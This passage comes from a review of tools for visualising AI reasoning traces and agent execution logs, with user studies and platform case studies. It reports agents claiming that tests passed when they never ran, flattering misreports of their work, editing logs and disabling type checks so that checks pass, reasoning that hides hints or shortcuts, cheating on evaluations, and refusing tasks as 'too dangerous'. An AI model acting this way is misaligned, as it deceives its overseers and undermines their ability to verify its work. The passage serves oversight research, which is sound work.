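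The first three rows give medians. People wrote better summaries of the model's approach with the displays, and one participant compared the plain text to a book without chapters. The workload was significantly lower with the blocks than with plain text, and 17 of the 18 people preferred one of the displays. The most striking improvement was in estimating how much of the trace was checking, but the displays show that share directly, so people only had to read it off.

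The displays did not make people better at judging whether the final answer was right, but there was little room for improvement because the questions were easy and almost everyone was already correct with plain text. The study leaves open whether the displays would help with harder questions. It does show that people can understand a trace better without getting better at judging its answer.

Participants also noticed that much of the text was redundant. One said that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. Seeing this redundancy could help a developer who wants shorter traces, even if it doesn't help a user decide whether to accept an answer.

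### The same argument as text and as a map

Wang and colleagues designed their study to isolate the effect of the drawing. GPT-5.4 wrote one argument for each answer, and the researchers showed it either as a map or as text with headings and bullet points. Both versions contained the same statements, but people using the map had to point at boxes to read the full sentences.

The study had 204 participants. Some solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. Others solved visual puzzles, choosing the picture that completes a pattern. Each person answered 15 questions, 10 of them hard. They gave an answer, read GPT-5.4's argument and then decided whether to change their answer. In five cases, the argument was for a wrong answer.

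The table shows how results with the map differed from results with text, in percentage points.

| What people did | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles only | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer | −14.4 | −19.9 | No significant difference |
| Rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a right answer | No significant difference | No significant difference | +18.6 |

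For verbal puzzles, the map reduced over-reliance only when the puzzles were hard. The benefit also seemed concentrated among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. Across both right and wrong answers, the improvement on hard verbal puzzles was 5.7 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

For visual puzzles, the map made decisions worse at both levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that an argument map matches the structure of a verbal puzzle, where each conclusion depends on certain clues. In a visual puzzle, people have to compare shapes, and the map makes them translate those shapes into words and back. Several participants asked for highlights on the picture itself.

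Wang and colleagues also think the map gave people a false sense of understanding, because they spent less time on visual puzzles with the map than with text (28.2 seconds against 36.7). They may be right, but the map mostly made people reject right answers, and did not make them significantly more likely to follow wrong ones. This fits better with people being unable to connect the boxes to the picture than with people trusting the AI too much.

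For both types of puzzle, the format that led to worse decisions got better ratings. On verbal puzzles, people who used the map made better decisions but were less satisfied and found the tool harder to use. On visual puzzles, they made worse decisions but found the map more engaging and helpful. Each person rated only one format, so these are differences between groups and don't show which format people would choose after trying both. They are still a good reason not to choose a display based on satisfaction ratings alone.

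### Why the results differ

The studies by Zhou, Felder, Wang and their colleagues measured different things, and their results are more compatible than they first appear.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Felder and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Short arithmetic solutions | Real traces from DeepSeek-R1 | Arguments written for a given answer |
| Mistakes to find | One planted error in each of nine solutions | None planted | Five arguments for wrong answers |
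| Did the text version have the same content? | No, it lacked the list of quantities and other aids | No, it lacked the labels and summaries | Yes |
| Main result | More mistakes found | Better summaries and less effort | Better on hard verbal puzzles, worse on visual ones |

Wang and colleagues' study is the best evidence about drawing itself, because only they gave both groups the same content. They found no benefit from drawing on easy verbal puzzles. School arithmetic is also easy for university students. This makes it more likely that the students in Zhou and colleagues' study benefited from the colours, lists and step controls than from the arrows.

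Whether a drawing helps also depends on the kind of mistake. A planted error is a single bad step in an otherwise sound solution, so a display that separates the steps tends to expose it. An argument for a wrong answer can be flawed in less obvious ways. When Wang and colleagues inspected 60 such arguments before their study, they found invented or incorrect evidence in 26, false conclusions from valid evidence in 30 and missing evidence in 10. A map can help a reader notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the boxes below it, but it helps less with missing evidence because the map has no box for it.

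None of the studies asked people to find a model's own mistake in a long trace, although this is what users and developers most need to do. Conklin and North cite a collection of 1,260 traces with about 247,700 steps, an average of almost 200 each. The results for solutions of four to seven steps may not apply to traces that long, because a display would have to hide most of the steps, possibly including the mistake.

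### Is the written reasoning the decision flow?

All these displays start from text the model wrote, but the model may have reached its answer another way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach. A diagram of that explanation would be clear and familiar, but it would not show how the model computed the sum.

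The model produced that explanation after its answer. A trace written before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model can use what it has already written and may be unable to do some steps without writing them down. But the trace can still leave out something that affected the answer.

One way to test whether a reasoning trace is faithful is to add a hint to the question and see whether the model's answer changes. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used this test and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the model whose traces ReTrace displays, did so 39% of the time. Even a perfect drawing of the trace would have omitted the hint for most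 of these answers.

Training can make the problem worse. In October 2026, Google described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* how developers had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not mean that the model took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

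Suppose a developer had used a timeline that coloured every mention of a shortcut red. After this training, the timeline would have had much less red in it. It would still have marked the text accurately, but it might have misled the developer into thinking that the model was behaving better.

Users of commercial systems often can't see the model's reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries of their models' traces. A diagram based on such a summary is two steps removed from the trace, which itself may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Developers can, however, read the reasoning text of several Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

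### When readers cannot check the answer

Palod and colleagues tested how written reasoning affects people who can't solve the problem themselves. Their study used text, not diagrams, but it is relevant to any display built from a reasoning trace. They recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian university entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and people earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

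| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 43.6% for those who saw summaries and 41.9% for those who saw traces. The researchers conclude that traces, like one-sided arguments, persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures do not support this for traces.

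The figures for one-sided arguments fit the conclusion better, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that traces and summaries did not protect people from wrong answers, since people shown either one still accepted more than half of them.

People judged answers less accurately when they rated the trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (55.8% correct) than when they rated it as unhelpful (66.7%). They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they rated as helpful. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. Either way, a display that makes a trace feel clearer could increase acceptance without improving judgement.

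Showing arguments on both sides looks promising, but it may also make people doubt correct answers. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions from 1 to 5. When people saw arguments that GPT-4o had written for wrong answers, they rated those answers nearly half a point higher. Adding an argument against each wrong answer removed most or all of this effect. But people rated right answers about 0.7 points lower when they saw arguments for and against them than when they saw no arguments. Two-sided explanations may therefore make people more doubtful in general, which helps only when the answer is wrong.

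### Checking the trace as an argument

One reply to these doubts is that a trace can be useful without being faithful, because a reader can check it as they would another person's argument. In the bathroom example, anyone who knows that 60 inches is 5 feet can see that step 3 is wrong, however the network arrived at "6 feet". If every step of a complete calculation is right, the answer is right too.

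User studies support this reply better than the idea that diagrams show how a model decides. People preparing a test introduced the errors in the arithmetic solutions, and GPT-5.4 argued for answers the researchers had already chosen. Neither text recorded how a model had reached its answer, but readers still found mistakes in both, and a diagram helped them in some conditions.

A bad step in the reasoning does not prove that the answer is wrong, since the model may have corrected the error later or found the answer in another way. Readers also need enough knowledge to check each step, which few people have for the entrance exam problems, and breaking the argument into boxes doesn't supply it.

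More importantly, a sound argument for a decision may not give the reason for it. Suppose the lender replaces its decision tree with a language model. The model reads the applicant's file and writes that the debt is above the lender's limit, so the application should be rejected. Every step may be correct under the lender's rules. But if the model approves people with the same debt who live in a richer district, the address made the difference, and the written reasoning doesn't mention it. An auditor could study an accurate diagram of that reasoning without discovering that the address mattered.

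The auditor would have to change the address in the file and run the model again. Another test is to delete a sentence from the trace and let the model continue, which is easy in tools with editable reasoning. Conklin and North caution that a different answer after an edit does not prove that the edit caused the change, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The auditor should therefore run both versions of the file many times and compare how often each leads to a refusal.

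## How can people follow what an AI agent did?

An AI agent's execution trace records what the agent did as well as what it wrote. An entry usually pairs an action with its result, such as a command and the output it produced.

A reasoning trace contains only what the model wrote, and the model may have reached its answer another way. An execution trace also contains results from outside the model. If an agent writes that it corrected a file, a reviewer can open the file. If it writes that a program works, the reviewer can look for the program's output or run it again. These checks can establish what happened but not why the agent did it, and the only explanation in the trace is usually the agent's own.

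### Too much to read

Execution traces are long even for small jobs. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on 20 software repair tasks. On average, a task took about four and a half minutes, 38 tool calls and 1.46 million input tokens. About 98% of those tokens were text the model had already processed, because an agent's software typically resends the session's history at each step. A reviewer can skip the repeats but would still have to read the 38 tool calls, their results and about 17,600 tokens of the agent's own output, which could easily take longer than the task did.

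Real sessions can be longer. *SWE-chat*, a collection of 6,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, contains 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. Organisations that test agents also must handle many traces at once. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one exercise that produced 6,390 traces, many of them as long as a novel.

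### Tests that never ran

Suppose the lender finds that repaid debts stay in its files. A developer asks an agent to fix the program that updates them and to run the tests. The agent leaves this invented trace:

| Step | Action | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the program | The program's text | 1 second |
| 2 | Changes one line | File saved | 1 second |
| 3 | Tries to start the tests | "Command not found" | 0.1 seconds |
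| 4 | Reads the file of tests | The text of 12 tests | 1 second |
| 5 | Reports that repaid debts now disappear and all 12 tests pass | | |

The tests never ran. The agent got the number of tests only from reading the file in step 4. A second language model might summarise the trace as "corrected the debt update, reviewed the 12 tests and confirmed that they pass". This summary presents the agent's claim as fact and omits the error in step 3, the only entry that would have made the developer suspicious.

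Misleading reports like this are common, though most are less serious. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used a language model to judge 4,788 sessions from *SWE-chat*. It found that in 34.7% of them, the agent described its work to the user more favourably than the trace supported. It rated 1.8% of the sessions as severe, for example because untested code went into use. Misleading reports appeared in only 5.7% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, so the rate varies a lot between groups of users. The researchers refined the model's instructions by checking samples, but nobody reviewed every verdict.

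Transluce's instructions for the judge cover cases like the invented one. If an agent claims that tests pass, the judge must search the trace for a test run and treat the claim as unsupported if there is none. A person can apply the same rule if the display makes a missing test run easy to notice.

### Timelines

A timeline shows the order of an agent's steps and how long each took. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) combines a timeline with a feed that uses different visual styles for the agent's reasoning, its tool requests and the responses. Users can also open the files the agent produced.

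In the invented trace, the test step would be a sliver on the timeline. A developer who knows that the tests normally take two minutes would see at once that something had gone wrong. Anyone else might overlook the sliver, because the longest steps take up the most space on a timeline.

Timelines are also hard to read when many agents work at once. AgentLens, an earlier system for simulations with several agents, groups individual events into broader behaviours that users can open to see the smaller ones inside.

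### Graphs of steps

A graph can show how an agent's steps depend on one another, which a chronological list does not. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws graphs for agents that repair faulty programs. Its compact view shows one node per step, and its detailed view splits each step into three nodes for the thought, the action and the result.

People label the links between nodes. If a test fails and the agent uses the failure to plan a repair in its next thought, the link from result to thought is "informative". If the agent draws the wrong conclusion, the link is a "misinterpretation". Users can then filter the graph to show, for instance, only repetition or only results that the agent ignored. In the invented trace, the link from "command not found" to the agent's next thought could be labelled "no influence".

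The labels make this display useful, but they take a lot of work to produce. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which two researchers labelled 14,000 pairs of nodes from 120 traces, and the first round alone took months. As in diagrams of reasoning traces, a link from a thought to an action does not show that the thought caused the action.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Trace*, avoid manual labelling. Their system follows scientific agents, which prepare data, run experiments and write up the results. It builds the graph while the agent works:

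1. The agent reports each subtask it has completed.
2. A second language model, the monitor, turns the report into a node and chooses the earlier nodes on which it depends.
3. A program with fixed rules rejects nodes that refer to missing steps or create loops.
4. The display adds the valid nodes and never changes the old ones.

Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology tried the system on seven research tasks. They judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links to be correct, but some of the errors mattered. After a long run, the monitor sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look like a sequence. In other cases, it failed to connect some experiments to the final report.

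A more basic weakness is that the graph starts from the agent's own reports. If the agent in the invented trace falsely reported that it had run the tests, the monitor could draw a node for that test run. The instructions also tell the agent not to report debugging, so it might leave out the failed command. A step that the agent never reports has no node, so it cannot lower the share of nodes that experts judge correct.

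### From a claim back to its evidence

Reviewers often start with the agent's final claim and want to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a display for tracing a claim back to its support. The software runs alongside the agent and copies the session's transcript, so it does not depend on the agent to report its own steps. Fixed rules sort the transcript into records. A language model then groups the records into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output, groups those into phases of work, and draws labelled arrows between them.

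Two kinds of arrow matter most for the invented trace. "Checked by" leads from a change to the test that checked it, and "supports" leads from evidence to a claim. If the tests had run and passed, a reviewer could follow this path backwards:

*changed line → checked by → test run → supports → "all 12 tests pass"*

The actual trace contains no test run, so the changed line has no "checked by" arrow and nothing supports the claim about the tests. Only the edited line supports the agent's other claim, that repaid debts now disappear, and that line proves that the agent changed the program but not that the change works. The summary presented both claims as equally certain.

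The model that draws the arrows could still get this wrong, for example by linking the claim to step 4, where the agent read the tests. A reviewer who saw only the arrow might accept the claim, but one who opened step 4 would find the text of 12 tests and no results. A missing arrow doesn't prove that a claim is unsupported either, because the model may have missed a link or the software may have failed to record an action. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records available and treat the graph only as an aid to checking.

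In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with networks. The function finds a short route that visits certain points in order. The agent's first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions deal with missing points, added a safeguard and ran a new test. In its final message, the agent mentioned one successful test run, but the graph showed which test covered which part of the function. A statement such as "the tests pass" can be true even when the tests cover less than a reader assumes, and the graph makes this easier to see.

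### Comparing repeated runs

The same agent can take different steps each time it attempts a task. Sajadi and colleagues mention two tools for comparing runs. InconLens lines up repeated runs by meaningful milestones, and SeaView compares runs across models, tasks and settings.

Comparing an agent's runs side by side reveals inconsistent behaviour, but a mistake repeated in every run can look normal. Suppose the developer gives the agent the debt task five times and it runs the tests in only four. The missing tests stand out in the comparison, even to someone who had not thought to check for them. But if the test command is missing from the machine, all five runs will fail at the same point and nothing will look unusual.

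### Stepping in during a run

When a developer finds a bad step, the usual choices are to let the agent carry on or to start again. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who wanted to correct a particular step without losing the good work before it. The users also doubted summaries written by agents and preferred to see recorded actions.

VibeTrace, the tool that Yan and colleagues built in response, draws each part of a task as a card containing a chain of actions. Each action is a node, which is larger if the action took longer and red if it failed. The node's opacity shows how many tokens the action used. The chain grows while the agent works. A user can select any earlier action, add an instruction and let the agent continue from there, which creates a new branch beside the old one. One user asked for a web page that suggests meals and disliked the colours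 the agent had chosen. The user went back to just before the agent started building and told it to agree on the design first, which kept the earlier discussion of features.

In the debt example, the developer could return to step 3, tell the agent how to install the missing test program, and keep the correction from step 2. Going back this way works well for files, but it would not undo an action with effects elsewhere, such as sending an email to a customer.

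AGDebugger offers similar control over teams of agents. According to Zhao and colleagues, its users can edit the messages that agents send one another and reset the team to an earlier point.

VibeTrace also turns corrections into written instructions for later tasks. An agent solved 68% of 20 new software problems with these instructions and 65% without them. The agent attempted each problem five times, so the difference is three more successes in 100 attempts and could easily be chance. A program, rather than a person, supplied the corrections, using standard phrases and with access to whether each solution passed the official tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people improve an agent's work by stepping in.

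### Do people understand more?

The evidence for these displays ranges from controlled comparisons to demonstrations by their designers:

| Display | Participants | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 people who had used coding agents | The logs of OpenCode, the agent it extends | 95% of answers correct, against 76%; 44.0 seconds per question, against 99.7 |
| AgentGUI | 8 people | Hermes Dashboard, an existing display for the same agent | 93% correct, against 80%; 90 seconds per question, against 145 |
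| Graph of Trace | 5 experts | Raw conversations, logs and code | Usability of 4.29 out of 5, against 2.51 |
| TraceView | 5 computer science researchers | None | Median of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs |
| LEDGER | None | None | Two case studies |

The VibeTrace and AgentGUI studies are the most informative because they measured performance and each person used both the new display and the one it was compared with. In both studies, people answered faster and more accurately with the new display. The AgentGUI study was very small, and one score of 50% with the older dashboard widened the accuracy gap. In the VibeTrace study, people answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real traces, such as where an error occurred or what caused it.

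Both studies measured how well people answer questions they are given, and the AgentGUI quiz also told participants where to find the relevant information. In the invented trace, "Did the tests run?" is easy to answer with almost any display, but it is hard to think of asking it when the agent has reported success. Neither study reports testing whether people notice a false claim without being prompted.

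The ratings are weaker evidence. The experts who rated Graph of Trace could see which display was new, and one baseline score is 0.8, which should be impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest graph, with 23 nodes, scored only 2 out of 5 for both usability and ease of interpretation, although another with 21 nodes scored well. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the display is not ready for workflows with hundreds of nodes. Participants in the TraceView study gave a median rating of 4 to the statement that the graph can be understood without guessing, but one person gave it 1. They wanted short descriptions on the nodes instead of codes such as "T0".

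Eight experienced users also tried VibeTrace on longer tasks and gave it 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, with no other tool for comparison. One of them investigated a run with three errors marked in red. The user opened each error and then read the agent's closing summary. The display made the errors easy to find, but the explanation, that the agent had lacked permission to write files, came from the agent's own summary.

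### Searching thousands of traces

Evaluators, who test agents before or after release, cannot examine every trace this way. AISI's Inspect software has a viewer in which the user chooses a test from a list and opens an individual attempt to see its messages and score, as described in AISI's *Log Viewer*. Evaluators increasingly use language models to decide which attempts to open.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with Inspect Scout, a companion tool that searches traces. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity problems. The researchers read some of the traces and found agents refusing to continue because a step was "too dangerous". They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which found a few more refusals but missed those worded differently. They then wrote instructions for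 a language model to sort each trace into one of four categories, from no refusal to refusal throughout, and compared its answers with a person's.

Dubois and colleagues warn that models doing such searches sometimes report content that is clearly not in the trace, or start doing the agent's task instead of assessing it. They recommend making the model cite the passage behind each finding. *Insights Generator* (2026) similarly requires an identifier and an exact quotation from the trace for every piece of evidence.

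Transluce's tool Docent answers questions about a whole collection of runs, such as why one version of a model does worse than another. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, its report cites every run behind each claim. Docent can also work in stages, for instance by searching each run for attempts to open files that do not exist and then grouping those attempts by cause. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* shows that users can inspect the instructions and output of every stage, so they can see whether a mistake arose in the search or in the grouping.

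CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to look for agents that had cheated on its tests. CAISI found that starting with a model that flagged too much helped, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases a model misses. It also combined the judgements of several models and had them cite message numbers so a person could go straight to the relevant passage. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

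### What the person can still check

A person who opens a flagged trace can check whether the quotation is real, whether the surrounding steps change its meaning and whether the behaviour fits the description. This reveals false alarms but not missed cases. Suppose an evaluator uses a model to search 1,000 traces for false claims about tests. The model flags 40, and a person confirms 30 of them. The evaluator now knows that 10 flags were false alarms, but not how many false claims the model missed in the other 960 traces.

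Dubois and colleagues therefore advise people to read a random sample of the traces that the model did not flag. If the evaluator reads 100 and finds 2 false claims, there are probably about 19 among the 960 unflagged traces, which would mean the model found about three-fifths of the total. If the sample contained none, there could still be up to about 27 at 95% confidence, almost as many as the search found. Estimating how often rare behaviour occurs requires a large sample, so people still have to do much of the reading that the software was meant to save.

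Actions that an agent failed to take are especially hard to find. Transluce reports that its judges had more trouble with these omissions, such as not starting a required review, because confirming one means checking the entire trace. If an agent wrote "all tests pass" without running the tests, a reviewer can quote the claim, but needs a complete list of the agent's commands to confirm that the tests never ran. A display that hides routine steps or shows only selected passages doesn't provide that list.

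The agent must also be unable to alter the trace. Transluce found agents writing entries in execution logs that only other, independent agents should have edited. Tests can also mislead, since an agent that cannot make its program pass may weaken the checks. In one session, an agent switched off type checking for whole folders of files, which disabled an automatic search for certain programming errors. Even an accurate log of later checks could then give false reassurance.

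In the debt example, the developer would do better to run the 12 tests than to study any of these displays. If the tests pass, the agent's claim about them is now true, although the agent had no basis for making it. The developer should also check that the agent did not change the tests, and try the program on a repaid debt in case none of the tests covers one.

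## What have existing platforms achieved?

Many visualisations of how AI systems reach decisions exist only as research prototypes, but some have become platforms that other people can use. We can compare these platforms by which models they accept, which part of the decision process they show, who they are for, what people have found with them, how they have been tested and whether they are still maintained.

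### explAIner

Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019), in *explAIner*, added a set of explanation methods to TensorBoard, the tool for inspecting neural networks during training. Their platform divides the work into three stages, which Wang and colleagues describe as well-recognised goals in this field:

1. Understand. The user sees a diagram of the network and clicks on a part to read a short article about it.
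2. Diagnose. The user chooses an explanation method from a toolbox. Some methods, such as LIME, explain the network's answer for one input. Others show how the numbers in one part of the network changed during training.
3. Refine. The software recommends a change, such as a different type of layer, and explains why it might help.

At any stage, the user can save a result as a card with notes, and later arrange the cards into a report. The third stage only provides advice, so the developer still has to rewrite the code and retrain the network.

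In an example from Spinner and colleagues, a network misread a handwritten 7, and two kinds of heatmap showed which pixels had influenced it. The software suggested adding convolutional layers. The new network read the digit correctly, and its heatmaps highlighted more relevant parts of the image. This shows that a user can complete the whole cycle, but not that the heatmaps were necessary, because convolutional layers are a standard choice for images and an experienced developer would probably have tried them anyway.

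Nine people tested the platform in sessions of about an hour: two novices, two people who used models in their work and five developers. Each worked with a member of the research team on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They were positive about the platform overall, and all of them liked the ability to save and report their findings. Many disliked the diagram of the network, and half thought the system too complex for beginners. Several did not trust the output of the explanation methods, a concern more common among developers and novices. Their doubt was reasonable, given the conflicts between attribution methods.

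The study recorded people's opinions but did not measure whether they found faults faster or more often than with TensorBoard alone. The "novices" were doctoral students in computer science, so the general public would probably have more difficulty than they did.

### The What-If Tool

Google's What-If Tool works with models that sort cases into classes or predict a number. It shows how a model's output changes with its input, but not how the model produces that output. It can handle about 100,000 rows of data on an ordinary laptop. Users can edit a case, compare groups or compare two models without writing code, although Schuler notes that connecting the tool to a model requires programming skills.

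One of its functions finds the most similar real case that received a different decision. *The What-If Tool* (2019) defines similarity by adding up the differences between two cases. For a numerical input, the difference is

*|a − b| / s*

where *a* and *b* are the two values and *s* is the input's standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. For a category, the difference is zero if the two cases match. Otherwise it is the probability that two cases picked at random would match.

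In the loan example, half of the applicants have high debt and half have high income, so a mismatch on either counts as 0.5. The refused applicant is at a distance of 0.5 from an applicant with low debt and high income, and 1 from one with low debt and low income. The tool would therefore show the closer applicant, who was approved with a score of 95. Because this is a real person in the data, the combination of inputs is at least possible.

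The nearest case can also reveal something odd about a model. In a demonstration with US census data, a neural network predicted whether people had high incomes. It gave a score of 0.336 to one person who had made $3,411 from selling investments. Raising this gain to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991, yet the most similar person whom the network classed as a high earner had made no such gain. A partial dependence plot explained this by showing that the network associated small gains with lower incomes than either large gains or none. About 90% of the people in the data had no gain.

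*The What-If Tool* also describes three cases in which people used the software for their own purposes. In the first, a researcher at a large technology company loaded a model that was already in use, along with 2,000 examples, and noticed that the partial dependence plot was completely flat for an input the researcher had expected to matter. The model had used this input in training, but a bug kept the input from reaching it in service. The researcher fixed the bug, which had gone unnoticed for some time.

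In the second case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's next health measurement. One version nearly always gave higher predictions. Plotting its training data revealed that the code had swapped the first and last measurements, so the model had learned to predict earlier measurements from later ones. Ordinary accuracy tests had missed the error because the test data contained the same swap.

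In the third, students at MIT drew on a collection of more than 150,000 records to train a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whether to search or frisk people they had stopped. As the students expected, age, race and gender mattered. But for many records, the nearest case with the opposite prediction differed only in the date, the time and the officer involved. The students concluded that the officer, an input they had not planned to study, was the most important. This finding is about their model and does not prove that officers treated similar people differently. Some officers may have had assignments in which searches were more common for reasons missing from the records.

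The first two cases are strong evidence that the tool can help experts find faults, because in each the user went on to identify the bug in the code. They do not show that people find more faults with it than with other methods. For example, changing the unused input and rerunning the model would also have shown that the input had no effect, but apparently nobody had tried this.

The builders also learned that more interaction is not always better. At first, moving the threshold for a positive decision instantly rearranged the dots for all the cases. Users found the constant movement confusing, so the builders replaced the dots with tables of correct and incorrect decisions.

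### The Learning Interpretability Tool

Google introduced a related tool for text in 2020 as the Language Interpretability Tool, and renamed it after extending it to images and tables. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a design based on three questions: why a model made a prediction, when it performs poorly and what happens after a controlled change to the input. The tool runs in a browser and accepts models that classify text, turn one text into another or produce structured results. It provides explanations of single predictions and measurements across many, and can generate altered inputs.

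One case study measures gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. For example, a user could enter "The nurse told the patient that she would return in an hour" and then change "she" to "he". If the system linked "she" to the nurse but "he" to the patient, the pronoun's gender changed its answer. Because a single sentence would not show a general bias, the user could test many sentences and compare the results by occupation and pronoun.

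The other case studies cover classifying text as positive or negative, and text generation. All of them demonstrate what the tool can do, but its developers chose the examples, so the studies are weaker evidence of practical benefit than the two bugs found with the What-If Tool.

### InterpretML and the Responsible AI dashboard

Microsoft released InterpretML, an open-source package for the programming language Python, in 2019. It can apply SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots to existing models, but its main contribution is a type of model that people can read directly, the explainable boosting machine. This model predicts with a sum:

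*score = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)*

where *β* is a constant, each *fᵢ* gives the points for one input and each *fᵢⱼ* gives extra points for a combination of two. For yes-or-no decisions, the model converts the sum into a probability. The package draws each *fᵢ* as a curve or bar chart and each *fᵢⱼ* as a grid of colours.

A model of this type could reproduce the loan scores exactly. For the refused applicant, it would start at the average of 60, subtract 30 for high debt, add 10 for high income and add 5 for having both, which gives 45. The Shapley values of −27.5 and +12.5 split the 5 points for the combination equally between debt and income. The chart for this type of model shows the model's own calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to it. This advantage applies only to models built this way, not to a neural network already in use.

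The best-known finding from such a model predates the package. In 2015, Rich Caruana of Microsoft and several colleagues described an earlier version that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. Its chart showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. Doctors could explain this, because hospitals gave these patients intensive care straight away, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. A rule-based model had revealed the same pattern in the 1990s, so the chart confirmed a known fault. Because asthma had its own term in the sum, an expert could remove the error without rebuilding the rest of the model.

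People can misread even readable charts. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues used InterpretML's charts and SHAP in interviews with 11 data scientists and a survey of 197. Many participants trusted the displays too much, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed.

The Responsible AI dashboard, which Microsoft introduced in 2021, combines several tools for checking an existing model. Data scientists can use it to look for groups with many errors, compare results between groups of people, rank the inputs, generate counterfactuals and estimate the effects of real-world actions from past data. The ranking of inputs relies on a surrogate model, so, unlike InterpretML's own charts, it may not match the original model.

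The search for errors uses a decision tree that predicts where the model goes wrong, rather than whom to approve. If a loan model made unusually many errors in one town, the tree could separate that town from the rest and show it in dark red. Because the search makes many comparisons, a group can stand out by chance, so the data scientist still has to check it on new cases.

Microsoft's example notebooks apply the dashboard to public data on subjects such as income and diabetes. They demonstrate its functions, but finding an error in an example model does not correct a system that people depend on.

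### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia shows the inside of language models, which the other platforms largely leave out. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It now covers many models with public weights, including versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. According to Neuronpedia's home page, users can search more than 50 million features and other directions in these models. Each feature has its own page, where users can test it on their own text.

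Language models write most of the labels for these features and make mistakes. In June 2025, Neuronpedia introduced a labelling method that also uses the words a feature promotes. With this method, the label for one feature changed from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities". The developers warned that the new method might miss subtle patterns across longer passages.

The service also lets users type a prompt and get an interactive attribution graph without installing software or renting a powerful computer. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025. By August the total had passed 7,000, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen in their part of a joint review by several laboratories. These figures show demand for the service, but they don't measure how many of the graphs taught anyone something new.

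Since August 2025, users have also been able to test a graph by strengthening or suppressing features (steering) and seeing how the output changes. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates this with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin".

| Change to the features | New answer |
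|---|---|
| Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Suppress "Texas" | Albany, the capital of New York |
| Add "California" | Sacramento |

All three results fit the two-step account that researchers had already given for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof. The demonstration is valuable because anyone with a browser can repeat it.

Other researchers have used the service to make new findings. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes a project by Giuseppe Birardi, who automatically grouped the features in graphs about US state capitals. Features in early layers worked across different prompts, whereas later features that promote a particular answer were more specialised. The groups had a replacement score of about 0.54, so they left nearly half of the influence on the answer unexplained. The project produced a finding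 about how a model works but did not correct a system in use.

The service has grown quickly. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, its blog, records these additions:

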